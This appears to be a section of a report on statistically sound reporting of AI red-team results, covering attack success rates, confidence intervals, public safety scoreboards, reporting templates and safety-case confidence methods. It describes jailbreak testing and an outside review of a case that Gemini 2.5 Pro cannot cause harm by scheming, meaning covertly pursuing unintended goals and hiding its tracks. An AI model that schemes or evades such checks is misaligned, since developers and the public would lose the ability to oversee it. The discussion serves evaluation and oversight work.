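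The reader also needs to know what counts as critical. Franco's study, which required four of five judges to agree on a break, found a success rate of 8.19% against the same model. The two findings are compatible because a model can often give forbidden answers without ever giving a critically dangerous one.

The card also says that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. A developer can lower an attack success rate just by blocking more requests, so a report should give both that rate and the rate of wrongly blocked requests.

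A percentage without a count is hard to use too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in July 2026 after US export controls that a jailbreak technique had prompted. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". Two very different tests would fit this description:

| Attempts | Attempts that got through | Share blocked | 95% interval for the share that gets through |
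|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 200 | 99.3% | 0.58% to 0.77% |

Only the larger test would show that the true blocking rate is above 99%. Either way, the figure applies to one technique, and an attacker who alters that technique may succeed more often.

A system card has no single attack success rate, even when it reports full counts. Anthropic published a newer card, for version 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines that card, listing cyber risks, harmlessness and agent safety as separate chapters, with prompt injection under agent safety. A single rate quoted for a model therefore covers only one of these threats.

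### Public scoreboards

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for 78 models. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse report the "chance of a break within one attempt", which at least makes the number of attempts clear. These were the results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
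| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker's front page gives each rate as a single figure without an interval. Whether these figures are good evidence that Astra resists chemical misuse better than Sol therefore depends on the size of the test. If the published rates were the true rates, a test would need about 3,500 independent attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

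Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and the front page does give counts for these. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about a hundredth of a percentage point. But each attempt is one user message, and a conversation can contain many. All the breaks came from 1,179 people, who averaged 133 each, while the other 74% of participants found none. The margin of error should therefore be calculated with people as the units, which would make it far wider.

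Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest scoreboard, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations and a new one that uses common adversarial techniques into one score. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

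The average can hide the difference that matters most for safety. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A model that refuses 93% and answers 92% gets the same score, although it complies with seven times as many harmful requests. A regulator should look at the two rates separately, each with its own interval.

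The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, who can run an open model without classifiers. But the scores therefore compare complete products with bare models, so they don't show which developer trained its model better.

Adding benchmarks to a composite score may provide less new information than it seems to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the differences between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A composite that includes several benchmarks of strictness can count the same trait repeatedly.

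A composite score also hides changes in rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco using both single messages and longer conversations. Considering both together gave a different ranking of the models, and a different picture of where they fail, than either kind of test alone. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ranks models by the attacker's cost instead. These scoreboards can rank different models as safest without any of them being wrong.

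Results with the same name may not be comparable. Stanford's *HarmBench* data page has results for 81 models on the 400 HarmBench requests. Those tests sent each request directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods. The two also used different judges, so their rates measure different things.

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. Kaur argues that filling it in is mostly a matter of reporting what laboratories already have. The running example suggests otherwise. These are the entries for the new model's clean result, using assumptions from earlier sections where the test itself gives no answer:

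| Field | Entry for the new model |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm and threat model | Blank, because the developer named neither |
| Attack procedure | Fixed list of prompts |
| Trial unit | Prompt |
| Number of trials | 520 |
| Breaks | 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation within groups | Assumed to be 0.1, with ten prompts per template |
| Effective sample size | 274, under that assumption |
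| Exact upper bound | 0.57% |
| Upper bound allowing for groups | 0.82%, under the same assumption |
| Smallest effect the test should detect | Blank, because nobody set one beforehand |
| Power | 22.6%, if that effect had been a halving from 1% |
| Evidence threshold | 0.01, for a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds |
| Success rate against an unsafe model | Assumed to be 1%, without a positive control |
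| Success rate against a safe model | Assumed to be 0.5% |
| Evidence per trial | 0.0073 bits, under those assumptions |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.073, under those assumptions |
| Strongest claim supported | The odds of a 1% rate, against 0.5%, fall tenfold |
| Distance from real use | Blank, for lack of real attacks to compare with |
| Consistency across rewordings | Blank, because each request had one wording |
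| Gap between known and new attacks | Blank, because the test held no attacks back |
| Whether the danger is too rare to test for | Not if 1% is the rate of concern |

Six of the form's 22 entries come from the test, eleven depend on an assumption, and five are blank. Filling the blanks for rewordings and new attacks would require more testing. The form is still useful with gaps, because a regulator can see that the likelihood ratio of 0.073 is too high to meet the threshold of 0.01 and that nobody measured how well the prompts detect an unsafe model.

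Chouldechova and colleagues want every test to specify three choices: the population of requests, the attacker's conditions and the success criteria. Kaur's template covers the first and most of the second, but it omits the success criteria and the judge's error rates. The correction for groups raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.82%, but the judge's errors can matter more. If the judge caught only one break in five, the upper bound on the true rate would be 2.9%.

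A regulator who adopts the template should add the definition of a break, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the tested model, and the number of responses that got no verdict. The form should also include the stopping plan and the exact version of the model and its safeguards. Even with these additions, two completed forms don't justify comparing two models because, as Chouldechova and colleagues would point out, the forms may describe different attackers or different definitions of success.

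### The ladder of claims

The template's "strongest claim supported" comes from what Kaur calls the claims ladder, a list of claims ordered by how many clean prompts they need. The columns give the elevated break rate that the developer wants to argue against, and the acceptable rate is half of it:

| Claim | Elevated rate of 1% | Elevated rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate is below a stated 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number |
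| The odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 |
| A model at the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 |

With 520 clean prompts, the developer can make the first four claims about a rate of 1%, but only the first about a rate of 0.1%. The developer can always make the first claim, but it may be worthless, since five clean prompts are enough to support an upper bound of 45%.

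The column for each kind of harm has to be chosen by deciding what rate would be unacceptable. Kaur instead describes the columns as if each kind of harm came with its own rate, such as "a category with a one percent base rate". But if a model's true rate were 1%, a test that found no failures would be the result of luck and no reason for reassurance. If developers choose the columns, they can choose 1% for everything and reach most levels of the ladder with a public benchmark. A regulator should choose the column for each kind of harm before the test, with lower rates for more severe harms.

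### How safety cases weigh evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Red-team results are usually only part of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0, by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to an argument that an AI system can't help with serious cyberattacks. The method asks how much each piece of evidence *E* supports a claim *C*. High confidence after seeing the evidence isn't enough, because the reader may have been confident already. The following two measures therefore compare the probability of the claim before and after:

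Keynes = log [P(*C* given *E*) / P(*C*)]

Eells = P(*C* given *E*) − P(*C*)

For the new model's clean result, let the claim be that its true rate is 0.1%, and let the only alternative be 1%. Three readers with different starting points get these values (using base-2 logarithms for Keynes):

| Probability before the test | Probability after it | Keynes | Eells | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
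| 2% | 69% | 5.1 bits | 0.67 | 110 |
| 50% | 99.1% | 0.99 bits | 0.49 | 110 |
| 91% | 99.9% | 0.14 bits | 0.09 | 110 |

By both measures, the test supports the claim strongly for the sceptic and hardly at all for the person who already believed it. The measures fairly describe how much each person's belief changed, but they are awkward for a published report because their values depend on the reader as well as on the test. The likelihood ratio is the better number to publish because it is the same for everyone who accepts the two hypotheses.

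Another of the method's formulas measures what a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(*C* given *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* given *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ given *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ given *E*₁)

A second test result raises confidence in a claim by a large factor when it would be surprising given the first result alone, but not if the claim is true. Suppose a clean benchmark has left someone 80% confident that a model is safe. Running the same prompts again with the model's randomness switched off will give the same clean result whether or not the model is safe, so confidence stays at 80%. Suppose instead that an expert campaign fails, and that such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The probability of failure is 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.74 overall, so confidence rises by a factor of 0.9/0.74, or about 1.22, to 97%.

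Diversity of evidence matters when a developer builds a strong conclusion out of weaker ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model persistently pursuing unintended goals) that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rate it as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests. Four pieces of evidence that each halve the odds will reduce them sixteenfold if they are independent, but only twofold if they all reflect the same underlying fact.

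### From evidence to overall confidence

Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, presumably, according to Barrett and colleagues, because the answer depends on the use and the danger. They also found that confidence falls quickly as an argument gains components. In a small fragment of the cyber argument, seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993^7 is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, they would be only 70% confident in the conclusion.

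The new model's clean result could meet the 99.3% standard for one narrow component. Under a uniform prior, it gives 99.5% confidence that the true break rate is no higher than 1%. But the argument also depends on components such as "these prompts resemble real attacks" and "the judge would have noticed a break", and more clean prompts cannot raise confidence in those to 99.3%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary. An argument with several separate routes to its conclusion could support higher overall confidence.

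Components without test data need probabilities from another source. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. As experts, they used fifty copies of one small language model, GPT-4o mini, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. When asked about weaknesses in the cyber argument, the panel gave a 69% probability that serious attacks may go undisclosed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over ten repetitions.

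Barrett and colleagues value the method because others can reproduce it. However, the 5 points measure only how consistent the model's answers are. Fifty copies of one model share its blind spots, just as two judges built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The test on forecasting questions also doesn't show that the panel is accurate about weaknesses in safety arguments.

In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby say the overall figure from their own method means little in absolute terms and is useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument.

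### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Stephen Barrett later led an outside review that applied the method to a real case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the review, which took six reviewers about four person-months.

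For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio measures this, but they published grades in words: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in real use. The situational awareness tests received the same two grades.

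The reasoning behind the grades is more informative than the words used for them. The reviewers gave considerable weight to Gemini's failure on a test that required a model to hide its tracks from start to finish, because a stealthy model should have done better. They gave less weight to its failure on a test that required long-term strategic rule-breaking, because a stealthy model that was bad at planning would have failed too.

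They gave three reasons for leaving numerical estimates out of their main text. Assigning the likelihoods would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The first two aren't decisive, because a grade of "moderate" is just as subjective as a ratio of 5, and overlapping evidence is as easy to count twice in words as in numbers. The third is stronger, because a precise ratio for the narrow claim would draw attention away from the wider one, where most of the doubt lay.

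A red-team report could give a number for the break rate on prompts like those tested, where counts and a positive control support one. For the claim that the model is safe in use, it could instead give a verbal grade and the reasons for it. The exercise still seems worthwhile, since the two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the process valuable, although they found its outputs "not directly useful".

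### What severity adds to frequency

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the model wrote an insult or gave working instructions for a weapon. Developers of safety-critical systems usually start from the possible harm. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case considered the same three factors as car makers: the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it, and how well someone could control it once it began. The company hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

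The same factors apply to jailbreaks. Severity depends on what the attacker could do with the response. Exposure depends on how many people can use the model and might try the attack. Control depends on whether the developer would notice the attack in time to stop it. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time may be tolerable in a small internal trial but dangerous in a free public service where anyone can retry it automatically.

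It is tempting to multiply each break by a severity weight and publish the average. This does nothing for a clean result, because zero breaks give a score of zero whatever the weights. Separate upper bounds are more useful. Suppose the new model's 520 prompts consist of 400 for minor harms, 100 for serious ones and 20 for critical ones:

| Severity | Clean prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
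| Minor | 400 | 0.7% |
| Serious | 100 | 3.0% |
| Critical | 20 | 13.9% |
| All | 520 | 0.57% |

The overall bound of 0.57% provides almost no information about critical harms, where the true failure rate could be nearly 14%. Lowering the bound for critical harms to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts on those harms alone, with no failures. Test sets often contain fewer prompts for the worst harms because these prompts are harder to write and need experts to judge, so the bound tends to be weakest for those harms.

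Severity grading needs its own rules. If one developer calls a jailbreak critical only when it works on every request in a subject area, and another calls it critical when it yields a single dangerous answer, their reports of "no critical jailbreaks" mean different things. Each developer should publish its definition of each grade before testing and have people grade the jailbreaks without knowing which model produced them.

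### One headline number or a full report

More established industries have standards that match the amount of evidence to the level of risk, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025 and knew of no common guidelines for assessing confidence in its safety cases. Without such a standard, a regulator who asks for "red-team results" may get whatever summary the developer prefers.

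A headline of "0% attack success rate" is easiest for customers and journalists to misread. They may think nobody can break the model and rank that model above one that broke once in 10,000 prompts, even though the second result gives an upper bound of 0.05%. In a longer report, readers without statistical training may mistake the 0.57% upper bound for the measured rate. A specialist is less likely to do that but may trust a likelihood ratio to two digits when the rates used to calculate it are guesses. The developer can also fill the eleven assumed entries in Kaur's template with favourable values, and the completed form will still look rigorous.

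The headline can be more informative without being much longer: "No breaks in 520 prompts, with one response to each. The true rate for similar prompts could be as high as 0.57%." Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence visually to executives where possible. A chart of intervals by severity would quickly show how little the test covers critical harms.

Regulators should get the full form and the verdict on every prompt. Stanford's *HarmBench* page releases all 32,400 results for its 81 models, which shows that this is practical. With such data, a regulator can run paired tests, recalculate rates for any group of prompts and check a sample of the judge's decisions. Developers may have good reasons to keep dangerous prompts and responses secret. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case suggest that developers then state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument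 and, where possible, let trusted outsiders examine it under controlled access.
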